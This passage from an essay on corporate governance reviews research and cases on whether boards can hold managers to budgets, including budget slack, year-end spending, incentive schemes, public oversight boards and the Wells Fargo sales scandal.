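Other research has also found drawbacks to close monitoring. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2011) found that boards whose independent directors devoted themselves to monitoring monitored better but gave weaker advice, and their companies innovated less. Finegold and colleagues cite earlier studies in which companies with more outsiders on the board took fewer risks and spent less on research, and one in which companies did better when more insiders sat on the finance and investment committees. Those earlier studies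 are correlational and have the problems described above, but their results are consistent with Bowen's experiment.

The trade-off may arise partly because managers tell a strict board less, and partly because directors who spend a meeting on audit reports have no time left for product plans. Supervisory items already made up most of the agenda in the Israeli boardrooms.

Acquisitions, however, are not a reliable guide to what directors prevent. McKnight's Senior Living, a trade news site, reports on research from Rice University which found that companies made almost 4 per cent fewer acquisitions after an independent director died than companies that had not lost one. If independent directors hold managers back, the companies that lost one should have made more. The researchers suggest that the death may remind chief executives of their own mortality. The director may also have been encouraging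 the deals.

A fall in total spending also doesn't show whether the board changed a plan, stopped a project or was never asked to approve one. Managers may even have dropped a sound plan because they didn't expect the new directors to understand it.

### Budgets

There is even less evidence that independent directors hold managers to a budget. The most relevant result comes from Britain, where the Cadbury Report of 1992 recommended that every listed company have at least three independent directors. Dahya and McConnell (2007), in *Board Composition, Corporate Performance, and the Cadbury Committee Recommendation*, studied the companies that followed this advice. According to Finegold and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of the study, companies that added outside directors raised their return on assets by nearly two percentage points a year, after allowing for past performance, and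 their operating expenses grew more slowly.

One would hope to see slower growth in expenses from a board that took budgets seriously. But companies could decline to follow the Cadbury recommendation if they explained why, and Guo and Masulis argue that this makes it a weaker experiment than the compulsory American rules. Managers who had already decided to cut costs may have been happy to appoint new directors at the same time. The result also doesn't show whether companies kept to the budgets their boards had approved, since a company can spend less than last year and still exceed its budget.

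Of these studies, only the private equity one compares managers' results with targets they had agreed with the board. Missing those targets made dismissal more likely, but the directors' opinion of the chief executive's competence had a much larger effect. When the law gave boards the power to dismiss, they became about twice as responsive to that opinion but no more responsive to missed targets. Even these directors, who had money at stake and received a new report every six months, used the plan mainly as one piece of evidence about the chief executive.

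## Can a board hold an organisation to a budget?

Managers supply most of the numbers in the budget a board approves, so they have a lot of influence over how hard it will be to meet. Jensen (2003), in *Paying People to Lie*, follows one company through its budget year. In May the finance and strategy chiefs work backwards from stock analysts' forecasts to set a profit target. Over the summer the division heads submit forecasts that fall well short of it, and the chief executive bargains with them over who will make up the gap, with the better negotiators taking on less of it. In November top management presents the budget to the board, which approves it. A director who sees only this final version can't tell which numbers the division heads believed.

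Over five years, net income was the only planned figure the company ever achieved. Revenue and expenses differed from the plan by at least 10 per cent, and when revenue fell short, managers usually cut research and investment to meet the profit target. A board that cares about a particular kind of spending, such as the computing power that OpenAI pledged to safety research, has to check that spending as well as the total.

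### Padding

Budget slack is the margin managers gain by understating what they can achieve or overstating what they need. Schiff and Lewin argued in *The impact of people on budgets* (1970, reprinted in 2019) that managers can best reach their personal goals with a slack budget, so they will use their influence over the budget to get one. In a 1973 survey by Mohamed Onsi, 80 per cent of middle managers said they bargained for slack. Top managers said they knew at least roughly how much there was.

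Padding therefore doesn't always deceive the boss, who may allow for it. A board is further from the original estimate. If a plant needs $100 million, and the plant manager, the division head and the chief executive each add only 10 per cent for safety, the directors receive a request for $133 million.

Pressure to meet the budget can make this worse. Merchant (1985), in *Budgeting and the propensity to create budgetary slack*, found that managers were more inclined to create slack when the company put more weight on meeting targets, and less inclined when their superiors could detect it. A board that insists on targets without being able to judge them may just get easier targets. But *Budgetary Slack in Ireland* cites research in which an emphasis on budgets improved managers' performance.

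Wim Van der Stede later found that rigid controls reduced slack in business units but made managers concentrate more on short-term results. According to a summary on the Management And Accounting Web, he had expected more slack in units that compete by offering distinctive products, because head office has more trouble detecting it there. He found no significant direct link, but such units, like the more profitable ones, had looser controls, which left more room for slack.

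### Shifting results and spending up

Managers can also meet a budget by moving sales and expenses between years. Under a typical bonus plan, as Jensen describes it, a manager earns no bonus below about 80 per cent of the target and nothing extra above about 120 per cent. A manager just short of the minimum gains by booking next year's sales early and putting off expenses. A manager who has no hope of reaching the minimum, or who has already reached the maximum, gains by delaying sales and bringing expenses forward, since this year's bonus stays the same and next year's results look better.

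Jensen watched the top managers of a manufacturing company time sales and losses around their bonuses. In September they told the board and customers that prices would rise by 10 per cent on 2 January, which encouraged customers to order early. In November, when it became clear they would miss their bonuses anyway, they announced the largest quarterly loss in the company's history. The directors knew about the price rise, but it would have looked like an ordinary business decision. At another company, managers shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands and finished them there at great expense so that they could record the sales in time.

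These are anecdotes, and Jensen knew of no good estimate of the total cost. Surveys suggest that executives are often willing to sacrifice some of their company's value for financial incentives. *On a Spending Spree*, by Décaire and Sosyura, cites one in which 78 per cent were prepared to do so.

The evidence on spending before a deadline is much better. Décaire and Sosyura examined daily advertising purchases by 539 American companies between 2010 and 2019. In the last four weeks of the financial year, spending rose by an average of 44 per cent, but only where the manager had spent less than in the previous year. The average manager used 88 per cent of the surplus remaining at the start of those four weeks. Managers who had already reached the previous year's total cut their spending by 46 per cent in the last month, whatever opportunities came up.

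The late advertisements brought in less revenue than others by the same managers and were more likely to lose money. The pattern also held at companies whose financial year ended in other months, so Christmas doesn't explain it. When a company moved its year-end from June to December, for example, the poor results moved too. Managers whose deadline fell while television networks were selling their best slots did not waste the money, so the waste seems to come from having to spend when there is little worth buying.

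Independent directors evidently don't prevent the year-end rise in spending. Chicago Booth's *How the Budgeting Tail Wags the Corporate Dog* reports the same rise among 347 listed companies, and stock exchanges require most of them to have a majority of independent directors. The rise was smaller in companies with large shareholders or private equity owners, and its effects were worse in companies with more layers of management between the chief executive and the people spending the money.

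Governments have the same problem. Liebman and Mahoney (2013), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that American federal computing projects bought at the end of the year were 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely than others to be of below-average quality. One agency could carry unspent computing money into the next year, and it had neither the year-end surge in spending nor the drop in quality. Liebman and Mahoney estimate that letting agencies carry money over would produce gains of up to 13 per cent. A board could adopt the same rule without knowing anything about computers or advertising, though it would then have to track the balances managers built up.

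### The ratchet effect

Managers spend their surplus partly because they expect to lose it. Décaire and Sosyura found that managers who finished the year with money left over tended to get less the next year. In one survey they cite, 62 per cent of executives said their advertising budgets hardly changed from year to year.

The same thing happens with performance targets. If the board bases next year's target on this year's results, managers may hold back because a good year makes the next target harder to meet, which is known as the ratchet effect. In one of Jensen's examples, a manager could raise performance by 10 per cent, but only by working harder every year from then on. If the target rises to match, she earns a bonus for the improvement only once.

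It is hard to measure how common this is, because managers don't report the results they could have achieved. Jensen relies on Donald Roy, who worked in a machine shop for almost a year and secretly recorded what he and his colleagues produced. Roy estimated that output would have risen by between 33 and 150 per cent if they had stopped holding back. Jensen concludes that companies could raise productivity by 50 to 100 per cent where such problems exist. One machine shop is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The shop's bonus plan also had a cap, which would have discouraged effort even if workers hadn't feared higher targets.

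### Paying for an honest forecast

Suppose a manager knows her plant can produce 100 units, and head office pays her 20 per cent of whatever she produces above her own forecast. She gets a bonus of 4 if she forecasts 80, but nothing if she truthfully forecasts 100.

Jensen would stop tying bonuses to targets. If head office pays a manager 20 per cent of everything she produces, her pay is the same whatever she forecasts, and she has no reason to lie. Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model* (1976), thought this would work only where nobody needs to plan around the forecast. A factory that depends on her parts has to know in advance how many are coming, and a manager whose pay doesn't depend on her forecast has little reason to make it carefully.

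Weitzman analysed a scheme that Soviet planners had introduced in 1971, which rewards managers for accuracy. The planners begin by giving an enterprise a tentative target and a tentative bonus. The enterprise then makes its own forecast, and three coefficients determine what it gets:

- The bonus rises by β for each unit that the enterprise adds to the tentative target.
- If output turns out higher than the forecast, the bonus rises by α for each extra unit.
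- If output turns out lower, the bonus falls by γ for each missing unit.

The scheme works if α < β < γ. The last column of the table uses 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and sets the tentative target and bonus at zero to keep the arithmetic simple. Output is 100 in every case.

| Forecast | 20% of output above forecast | 20% of all output | Weitzman's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4 | 20 | 28 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
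| 120 | 0 | 20 | 26 |

A forecast of 80 earns 24, plus 4 for the 20 units above it. A forecast of 120 earns 36, but the manager loses 10 for falling 20 units short. An accurate forecast earns the most because she receives more for a unit she forecast than for an unexpected one, and loses more for each unit she falls short than she gained by forecasting it. The higher payments in this column don't make the scheme expensive, since head office can lower the tentative bonus, which reduces all three by the same amount.

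If she isn't sure what she can produce, raising her forecast by one unit gains her 0.1 if she meets it (0.3 instead of 0.2) and costs her 0.2 if she doesn't (0.5 less 0.3). She should therefore keep raising it until she is only twice as likely to meet it as to miss it. In general, she picks the forecast that she has a (γ − β)/(γ − α) chance of meeting, which here is two in three. Head office can choose how cautious it wants forecasts to be by setting the coefficients. Weitzman suggests basing them on what an expected unit, a surprise unit and a missing unit are each worth to everyone else.

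This is a clever solution, but few organisations use it, and there are several likely reasons:

- It only weakens the ratchet effect. A manager who forecasts 100 and produces 100 has told head office what to demand next time. The Soviet planners were supposed to fix the numbers for five years, but vague provisions allowed them to change targets in extraordinary situations.
- It is hard to run. Weitzman mentions reports that some enterprises had trouble understanding the scheme and that planners weren't sure how strictly to apply it. He found no evidence that they had seriously analysed how to set the coefficients.
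- It also determines what managers earn. Miller and Murrell (1984), in *The Applicability of Information-Revealing Incentive Schemes in Economic Organizations*, showed that planners who want an efficient result have only one bonus formula available, and so only one distribution of managers' incomes. If they also care about that distribution, no optimal formula exists.
- A forecast often affects more than a bonus. If head office gives more capital to divisions with better prospects, a manager may give up some of her bonus to get a bigger division.

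Atkinson (1985), in *Truth-inducing schemes in budgeting and resource allocation*, likewise concluded that the Soviet plan works only under demanding conditions. Sales forces may come closest to meeting these conditions, since a salesperson's results are easy to count. *Salesforce incentives, market information, and production/inventory planning* describes a related scheme that Gonik put into practice and published in 1978.

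Changing the pay formula may not be enough. Jensen cites a laboratory study by Schweitzer and colleagues in which people who had just missed a goal lied about their results 48 per cent of the time when they were paid for reaching it and 35 per cent of the time when they were not. The figure was 15 per cent when the experimenters had only asked them to do their best. Abandoning goals has a drawback too, because about 90 per cent of studies find that goals improve performance. Still, the board sets the chief executive's pay, so it can at least remove the thresholds and caps that reward moving profits between years.

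### The soft budget constraint

Even an accurate budget won't restrain managers who expect someone to cover the overspending. The Hungarian economist János Kornai saw this in socialist economies, where state-owned enterprises lost money year after year and the state kept covering their losses. He called this a soft budget constraint. An enterprise has a hard constraint if it must cut its spending or close when the money runs out. Under a soft one, its managers have little reason to economise and more reason to seek favour with the officials who decide on rescues.

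Rescues can happen even when the rescuer behaves sensibly. In the glass manufacturer example, managers had spent $95 million by July on a factory whose estimated cost had risen from $500 million to $650 million. Suppose the finished factory will be worth $600 million. The directors would have refused it at the start if they had known the true cost. But they can't recover the $95 million, and finishing the factory will cost another $555 million, so the company is now $45 million better off if they let the managers carry on. If the managers foresaw this, they had good reason to submit the low estimate.

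The board could stop the factory anyway, to show other managers that it will not pay for overruns. That costs $45 million now in return for more honest estimates later. Releasing money in stages is cheaper, because the directors can learn the true cost before they have much to lose. Both approaches work only if managers believe that the directors will refuse more money. Managers have less reason to believe this when the chief executive helped to choose the directors, and companies with co-opted boards tend to invest more.

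### New York

Some governments have given outside boards much greater power over budgets. New York City had borrowed for years to pay its running costs, and in 1975 lenders stopped buying its debt. In September the state legislature passed the Financial Emergency Act, which created the Emergency Financial Control Board. Its seven members were the governor, the mayor, the state and city comptrollers, and three private citizens whom the governor appointed. The board could reject the city's multi-year financial plan, its borrowing and its labour contracts, and it controlled the accounts that received the city's revenue. The act also froze wages and gave the city until its 1978 financial year to balance its budget.

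The board refused to approve the contract that had ended a teachers' strike that autumn, but the unions also had a good deal of power. In October the trustees of the teachers' pension fund at first refused to buy bonds that the city needed to sell to avoid default, and agreed only hours before the deadline. In 1976 New York's highest court struck down the state's suspension of payments on the city's short-term notes, so the city could not solve its problem by delaying those payments. In 1978, in *Subway-Surface Supervisors Association v. New York City Transit Authority*, the same court upheld the wage freeze.

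The city cut tens of thousands of jobs, introduced tuition fees at its public university and raised the subway fare from 35 to 50 cents. It balanced its budget under standard accounting rules in 1981, and the board gave up its power to approve budgets in 1986. The board doesn't deserve all the credit, because lenders had already cut the city off and federal loans of up to $2.3 billion a year gave it time to adjust. The rescue was conditional, so the city had to keep satisfying the board while it needed the money.

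### Washington

Congress created a similar board for the District of Columbia in 1995, when the city was close to running out of cash. The president appointed its five members, and no city official had a seat. The board could reject the city's budget, council laws, contracts and borrowing. Congress also created a chief financial officer whom the mayor could not dismiss without the board's consent.

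Most of the resistance came from elected officials. Mayor Marion Barry fought the loss of his authority, and in 1997 Congress moved nine city departments from his control to the board's. In 1996 the board had dismissed the school superintendent and transferred most of the elected school board's powers to trustees it chose. A federal appeals court ruled in *Shook v. District of Columbia Financial Responsibility and Management Assistance Authority* (1998) that the board had no authority to delegate those powers to the trustees.

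The city's accumulated deficit peaked at more than $500 million, but the city ran a surplus every year from 1997 to 2000. By law, the board could give up control only after four balanced budgets in a row, and it did so in 2001. The board again had help, this time from the 1997 law, which moved the cost of the city's prisons and a large pension debt to the federal government, and from a booming economy.

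### Puerto Rico

Puerto Rico owed more than $70 billion when Congress passed the Puerto Rico Oversight, Management, and Economic Stability Act in 2016. The act created a board of seven voting members whom the president appoints. The governor or a representative attends without a vote. If the governor and legislature don't produce a budget that fits the board's fiscal plan, the board can write one, and that budget takes effect as though they had passed it. The board can also ask a court to block laws that conflict with the plan, and it represents the government in a form of bankruptcy.

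The courts have mostly taken the board's side. In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that the governor could not spend money left over from earlier budgets unless the board had authorised it. Creditors and an electrical workers' union argued that the board's members held office illegally because the Senate had not confirmed them, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument in 2020. In 2023 the courts struck down a law that had restored employment protections for private-sector workers.

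The legislature had more success when the board needed it to pass legislation. In 2018 the island's Senate refused to repeal a law on unfair dismissal, and the board could not force it to. When the board needed a law to issue new bonds in 2021, the legislature insisted on no cuts to existing pensions, and the board dropped the cuts it had planned. Teachers still walked out the next year over changes to the pensions they had yet to earn.

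Puerto Rico's bankruptcy plan, which took effect in 2022, cut about $33 billion of claims to a little over $7 billion. This was a large achievement, but it came from making creditors accept less rather than from careful spending. The island's oversight board can't close until the government has balanced its budget four years in a row and can borrow at reasonable rates. In 2025 the board was still operating, and the island's electricity company was still bankrupt. That August President Trump dismissed most of the board's members, although federal law allows him to remove them only for cause.

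### How these boards differ from a company's

Company directors formally have most of these powers, but the public boards used them much more. This was partly because lenders had already refused to keep financing the old budgets, a pressure that profitable companies rarely face.

The officials also had little power over the public boards that controlled them. Neither Barry nor a governor of Puerto Rico could remove a member, and the mayor of New York had one vote in seven. In a company, the chief executive often has a say in who joins the board and who stays. Officials in Washington and Puerto Rico also had a reason to cooperate, because they could get rid of the board by balancing the budget for four years. A company's managers lack that incentive, since they will have a board over them however well they keep to their budgets.

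Company directors can dismiss the chief executive, a power these public boards lacked. The public boards had to work with whomever the voters chose, so they went through contracts and spending plans line by line. Company directors more often let the chief executive spend, then replace him if the results are bad, which doesn't stop an overrun while it is happening.

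## How much can outside directors find out?

Directors can't stop an overrun in progress unless they know about it, and most of what they know comes from the managers. In the glass manufacturer example, the board learned in July that the factory was $25 million over plan because the managers said so in their quarterly report. If the managers had described the $25 million as early payments to contractors, few directors could have contradicted them.

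### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A board has formal authority over a new factory because the managers can't build it without approval. But if only the managers know which factories would make money, they have the real authority.

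Directors who are neither lazy nor timid may still approve whatever managers recommend. Suppose there are several possible projects, some of them disastrous, and the directors can't tell which is which. They would be reckless to choose one themselves. As long as the managers' interests overlap somewhat with the shareholders', the directors do better to accept the managers' recommendation, even though the managers may have their own reasons for making it.

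Directors can regain real authority by investigating projects themselves, but managers who expect the board to overrule them have less reason to investigate. The table shows this trade-off with invented numbers. The best project would earn shareholders $100 million, but the managers prefer another. If the directors learn what the projects are worth, they choose the best one. If only the managers learn this, the board approves the managers' favourite. If nobody does, the company builds nothing.

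| Value of the managers' favourite to shareholders | Expected gain if directors have a 20% chance of learning and managers 80% | Expected gain if each has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $90 million | $77.6 million | $72.5 million |
| $40 million | $45.6 million | $60 million |

In the top row, the managers want nearly the same thing as the shareholders, and closer oversight costs about $5 million because the managers look for fewer projects. In the bottom row, the managers want something much worse for the shareholders, and closer oversight gains more than $14 million. The table leaves out the cost of the directors' time. Aghion and Tirole limit this argument to new ideas. Where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong, as with embezzlement, closer checking just makes people behave better.

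Directors lose real authority when they have too much to decide or start too late. Aghion and Tirole remark that directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to rubber-stamp it.

Managers can keep the directors uninformed. In the model, a manager gains from a better-informed board only if the board's preferred project is worth more to him than the chance of getting his own favourite approved. The more his aims differ from the board's, the less he will tell the directors.

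### Why a strict board may learn less

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005 working paper, published in final form in 2007) applies similar reasoning to a board that both advises and monitors the chief executive. In the model, the right project depends on two facts. The chief executive learns the first, such as which markets the company could realistically enter. The directors can work out the second, such as how those markets will develop, but only once they know the first. If he tells them, they give him better advice, but they also know enough to overrule him. He dislikes being overruled because he prefers a different project and values being in charge.

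In a simplified example with invented numbers, a chief executive values the better advice he would get by sharing what he knows at 1, and control over the decision at 10. With a strict board, sharing makes the directors 15 percentage points more likely to overrule him. His expected loss is 1.5, which is more than the advice is worth, so he keeps quiet. With a friendly board, sharing makes them only 5 points more likely to overrule him. His expected loss is 0.5, so he shares. At 10 points, he would be indifferent.

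In the full model, he shares his information if

V₀ − V₁ + I × V₁ × (V₁ − b) ≥ 0.

V₀ measures how uncertain he is about the best project without good advice, and V₁ measures how uncertain he remains with it, so V₀ − V₁ is what he gains from the advice. I is the board's independence on a scale from 0 to 1, b is the value he puts on control, and I × V₁ is how much sharing information raises the chance that the board will take over the decision. The V₁ inside the brackets, which the simplified example leaves out, is there because he would rather the directors were well informed if they are going to overrule him anyway. When b is larger than V₁, each increase in independence makes him less willing to share information.

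If the chief executive would share information even with a fully independent board, shareholders should elect one. If he wouldn't, they can elect a board just friendly enough that he will, or elect a fully independent board and accept that he will tell it nothing. The second option makes sense only if directors can often learn the facts without him.

Adams and Ferreira admit that it would be hard to test how much managers tell their boards. The finding that outside directors help where information is easy to get and hurt where it is hard to get fits their argument. But it would also fit a simpler explanation, that managers hide nothing and outsiders just don't understand complicated companies. Adams and Ferreira propose separate boards for advising and monitoring, so that a chief executive can consult the first without helping the second to overrule him. I expect this to depend on the advisers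 keeping what they hear to themselves.

A chief executive can also protect himself by picking complex projects that outsiders find hard to follow, according to the model in *Advising and Monitoring CEOs* (Baldenius, Melumad and Meng, 2010). In the same model, a chief executive who badly wants to build an empire may prefer a board full of monitors. Such directors produce few ideas of their own, so they leave more decisions to him, and he would rather make decisions under scrutiny than not make them.

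### What directors have time to learn

Directors of a large company may fail to understand it even when nobody hides anything from them. Steven Boivie and three co-authors reviewed almost 300 articles for *Are boards designed to fail* (2016) and concluded that directors of most large companies probably could not monitor managers continuously, even if all the directors were capable and well motivated. Conversable Economist's *Corporate Boards Stop Expecting the Impossible* (2016) quotes their suggestion that some companies may be "too big to monitor".

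In *Overcoming barriers to effective board oversight* (2016), a summary for accountants in FM magazine, Boivie and colleagues use General Electric as an example. In 2015 the company had revenue of $117 billion, more than 300,000 employees, and businesses in aviation, health care, water treatment and finance. Its part-time directors attended 13 board meetings that year. If each meeting took a full day and required another day of preparation, each director would have spent 26 days on board meetings, plus any time spent on committee work.

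One paper lists ten barriers to effective monitoring by outside directors. Three concern the directors' other jobs, which may take too much time, be too complex, or have too little in common with the company's business. Five concern the board: its size, how rarely it meets, differences among its members, habits of deference and the chief executive's power. The last two are the size and complexity of the company. Some barriers are hard to fix because the obvious solution makes another one worse. More frequent meetings would help, for example, but companies like to appoint serving chief executives, who have the least time to attend.

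Boivie and colleagues think boards work better as advisers, and for short periods when the company has to replace its chief executive or consider an acquisition. The Israeli boards fit this description fairly well, since they approved nearly everything but several replaced their chief executives. Overseeing a budget, however, requires a board's attention all year.

Hambrick, Misangyi and Park (2015), in *The Quad Model for Identifying a Corporate Director’s Potential for Effective Monitoring*, are more hopeful, because they think that a single well-qualified director can make a large difference. They argue that an effective monitor needs four qualities:

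- independence, so that she can be objective;
- expertise in the matter at hand, which may be accounting, acquisitions or environmental rules;
- "bandwidth", meaning enough time and attention;
- motivation to exert herself for the shareholders.

The same person has to have all four qualities. Suppose each of ten outside directors has an even chance of having each quality, and having one makes a director no more likely to have another. On average, only one director in 16 would have all four, and there would be a 52 per cent chance that none of the ten did. This might help explain why the share of independent directors predicts so little about a company's performance. Hambrick and colleagues also think two qualified directors are much better than one because they can back each other up.

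Hambrick and colleagues suggest ways to test this theory but do not test it. They also cite a study in which journalists were the first to detect 29 per cent of major corporate frauds, and ask why directors couldn't find these frauds if reporters could do so from outside.

### How bad news gets lost

Directors see only information that has already been summarized several times. Hambrick and colleagues point out that even well-meaning chief executives send their boards highly condensed information, partly to save busy directors' time. Lower in the company, staff may not report a problem at all. *Organizational Silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) argues that employees keep quiet when they believe that speaking up is useless or dangerous. Managers who fear criticism, or who assume that they know best, encourage this belief.

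When no director raises a concern, each may wrongly conclude from the others' silence that there is nothing to worry about.

### Wells Fargo

Branch employees of Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, tried to meet their sales targets by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. After the bank settled with regulators in September 2016, its independent directors investigated. Their *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) describes in unusual detail what the board heard.

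The branches belonged to a division called the Community Bank, which Carrie Tolstedt ran from 2007. In many cases, its leaders set sales goals that they expected only half of the regions to meet. Employees often held back new accounts in December to count them in January, much like the managers Jensen described. The share of new accounts that customers funded with more than a trivial sum fell from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012.

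Some regional leaders complained that the goals were too high, but even senior people in the division were often afraid to disagree with Tolstedt. The departments that should have noticed a pattern looked at one case at a time. The human resources department had records of many sales violations but no way to add them up.

Before 2014 nobody told the directors that sales practices were a major risk, but since at least 2002 the audit committee had received material that referred to employees gaming the sales system. Some of it was in quarterly reports of 50 to 150 pages that also covered embezzlement, false expense claims and tellers who had manipulated their cash drawers.

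In December 2013 the *Los Angeles Times* published an article about the branches, and two months later management put sales practices on its list of noteworthy risks for the first time. Executives spent the next year assuring the board that things were getting better. In February 2015 they lowered their rating of the risk from high to medium, and the internal auditors reported that their review had found the controls on sales practices effective.

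That May, the Los Angeles city attorney sued the bank. Enrique Hernandez, who chaired the board's risk committee, asked for a presentation on the lawsuit and the wider problem. John Stumpf, the chief executive, told the people drafting it to include the number of employees the bank had dismissed. A revised draft gave a figure of about 1 per cent of the regional bank's employees for 2013 and 2014, but the figure was removed during a conference call. The participants whom investigators interviewed all claimed not to remember why.

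The directors concluded from the emails that Russ Anderson, the division's risk officer, had probably argued that the figure was unreliable, and that Tolstedt had backed her. The head of internal investigations had defended the data. His department had counted 1,229 dismissals and resignations over sales violations in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014.

On 19 May the risk committee heard instead that 230 employees had lost their jobs. That number was less than a tenth of the two-year total and came from a single investigation into employees who had changed customers' phone numbers to obstruct the bank's quality checks. The division had looked only for employees with at least 50 such violations in three months.

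The directors at this meeting were shocked to hear of even 230 dismissals, and Hernandez challenged the threshold of 50. But they left without the total they had asked for, believing that the problem was mostly confined to Southern California. The audit committee received accurate annual figures a year later. The board did not learn until the bank settled with regulators on 8 September 2016 that about 5,300 employees had lost their jobs since 2011.

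The directors thought Tolstedt and her risk officer had probably withheld the numbers because they wanted to deal with the problem in their own way. This is very close to the motive in Adams and Ferreira's model. A friendlier board might not have learned more, because that depends on the executive wanting the directors' advice, and there is little sign that Tolstedt did.

The four directors who led the investigation had their own reputations to protect. A California State Assembly document notes that one of them was Hernandez himself. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) calls the result an "in-house" analysis and points out that ISS, which advises shareholders on how to vote, had recommended voting against all four. Bloxham's *Here’s How Wells Fargo’s Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* (2017)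 complains that they largely ignored the board's own role. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, on her lawyers' advice. The account of the missing figure, which rests partly on emails, is therefore more credible than the directors' judgement of themselves.

The directors did admit that they should have brought the bank's scattered risk staff under central control sooner, insisted on detailed plans instead of accepting assurances, and pushed Stumpf harder to replace Tolstedt. Stumpf resigned in October 2016, and the board took back or withheld more than $180 million in pay from senior executives.

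The Federal Reserve, which supervises large American banks, also blamed the board. In February 2018 it barred Wells Fargo from growing until the bank improved its governance and controls, and the bank was to replace four directors within the year, according to a press release cited by House Financial Services Committee Democrats. Wells Fargo (2025) lists support for a more effective board and an independent review of the bank's improvements among the conditions for lifting this asset cap.

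The cap lasted more than seven years, until the Federal Reserve (2025) removed it on 3 June 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the enforcement action on 5 March 2026. *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* reports that other large American banks increased their assets by 18.5 to 141.8 per cent while the cap was in force, but Wells Fargo's barely changed.

### What would help

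Expert directors are the most popular remedy, and they should help when the business is hard to understand. A director who knew retail banking might have asked why so many customers never put money into their new accounts. But directors needed no expertise to understand the 1,229 dismissals. Boivie and colleagues suggest bringing back a few more insiders, who already know the company, or appointing retired executives, who have more time. Retired executives seem the safer choice, since insiders' careers depend on the chief executive, and Tolstedt's colleagues at Wells Fargo mostly deferred to her.

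In principle, internal auditors who answer to the board can bypass management. At Wells Fargo the audit committee oversaw the internal auditors, who had access to information about the sales complaints. They tested the bank's controls and mostly found them effective, but they didn't think it was their job to ask why so many employees were breaking the rules. A reporting line to the board is therefore not much use unless the directors also make sure the auditors are asking the right questions.

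Adding staff isn't enough either. By early 2016 the bank had more than 10,000 people monitoring risk. But while the scandal was developing, the chief risk officer got his information from the Community Bank's own risk officer, who answered mainly to Tolstedt. The chief risk officer could try to persuade Tolstedt but had little authority over her. The bank has since moved thousands of risk employees from the divisions into a central department.

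The case for giving directors their own staff is stronger, although the best evidence is a single investigation, done when the scandal was already public and the bank had every reason to cooperate. The independent directors hired a law firm, which conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents, and a data firm with unrestricted access to the relevant records. The directors didn't show management any findings until two days before publication. In less than seven months they learned far more than they had from two and a half years of presentations.

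No board could afford an inquiry like this every year, but finding the missing number in 2015 didn't require one. The head of internal investigations already had it, so a director free to call him could have got it in a few minutes. Adams and Ferreira's model suggests that such direct access is especially valuable to a strict board, because the chief executive's silence matters less when directors can learn the facts elsewhere.

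Directors can also use their formal authority to get information. Aghion and Tirole note that if some projects would lose money, an uninformed board can refuse to approve any proposal until managers show that it isn't one of them. This only works when directors can check the evidence, such as a count of dismissals or a signed contract. They still have to take a forecast of demand for solar glass mostly on trust.

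Even well-informed directors have to act on what they know. By October 2015 the Wells Fargo board had serious doubts about Tolstedt, and in December Hernandez and the lead independent director, Stephen Sanger, told Stumpf over dinner that she could no longer lead the division. Stumpf had worked with her for years and admired her as a banker, and she stayed in charge of it until the end of July 2016.

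## How do chief executives win over, replace or bypass their boards?

The simplest way for a chief executive to bypass a board is to delay, and delay kept Tolstedt in her job at Wells Fargo. Chief executives may also influence who joins the board, charm its current directors, surround themselves with loyal executives, or let the board adopt a policy and then not carry it out.

### A bargain over board seats

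In Hermalin and Weisbach's 1998 model, the chief executive bargains with the directors over his pay and who joins the board. He wants directors who watch him less closely. How much he gets depends on how much better the directors think he is than anyone they could hire instead.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a typical replacement would earn the company $100 million a year. The new chief executive is equally likely to be good, and earn it $120 million, or bad, and earn it $80 million. On average he is worth no more than a replacement, so he has nothing to bargain with. The directors also have good reason to watch him, because finding out which kind he is, and replacing him if he is bad, would earn the company an extra $10 million a year on average.

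After several good years, the directors think there is a 90 per cent chance that the chief executive is good. They expect him to earn the company $116 million, and losing him would cost $16 million a year. Finding out for certain whether he is good is worth only $2 million, so they lose little by agreeing if he asks for a friendlier board.

On this account, a board that becomes less independent under a successful chief executive may still serve shareholders well. But if his performance declines, the directors who have to notice are people he helped to choose. Graham, Kim and Leary (2017) point out in *CEO Power and Board Dynamics* that his successor then inherits the weak board and starts with more bargaining power. Hermalin and Weisbach also expected reforms to achieve little unless they changed the bargaining between chief executives and boards.

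### Boards from 1918 to 2011

Graham, Kim and Leary (2019), in *CEO-Board Dynamics*, tested these predictions on American listed companies between 1918 and 2011, with more than 16,000 chief executives. Most earlier studies compared different companies over a few years. With a longer record, Graham and colleagues could compare each company with itself under several chief executives, which removes the effect of lasting differences between companies. They counted a director as independent if he or she had never been an officer of the company and did not share the chief executive's surname. This loose definition would include a law partner who depends on the company's fees.

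The changes went in the direction the model predicts. Boards became more independent when a new chief executive arrived and less independent the longer he stayed, especially after good results. He also became more likely to chair the board. But the effects were tiny. Independence fell by 0.14 percentage points for each year he served, so a board of ten would take about 70 years to lose one independent director. The arrival of a new chief executive added one independent director at only about one company in twenty.

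The 2017 draft presented this pattern as support for the model. By 2019 Graham and colleagues had concluded that bargaining did affect boards but was not the main influence on them, which seems the better reading. Boards mostly stayed as they were, and those that started out relatively independent usually still were 30 years later. When a company hired its chief executive from outside, the board became less independent at first and more so later, the opposite of what the model predicts. Succession planning may also explain part of the change when a new chief executive takes over. For example, an inside director who competed for the job and lost may leave the board.

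After 2002, board independence no longer fell as chief executives stayed longer, but the tendency of long-serving chief executives to become chairman grew stronger. Hermalin and Weisbach would have expected this, because a chief executive whom the rules prevent from having fewer independent directors can ask for the chair instead. The timing is consistent with the rules having caused the change, but other things changed in those years too, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with companies that the rules did not affect.

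### Co-opted directors

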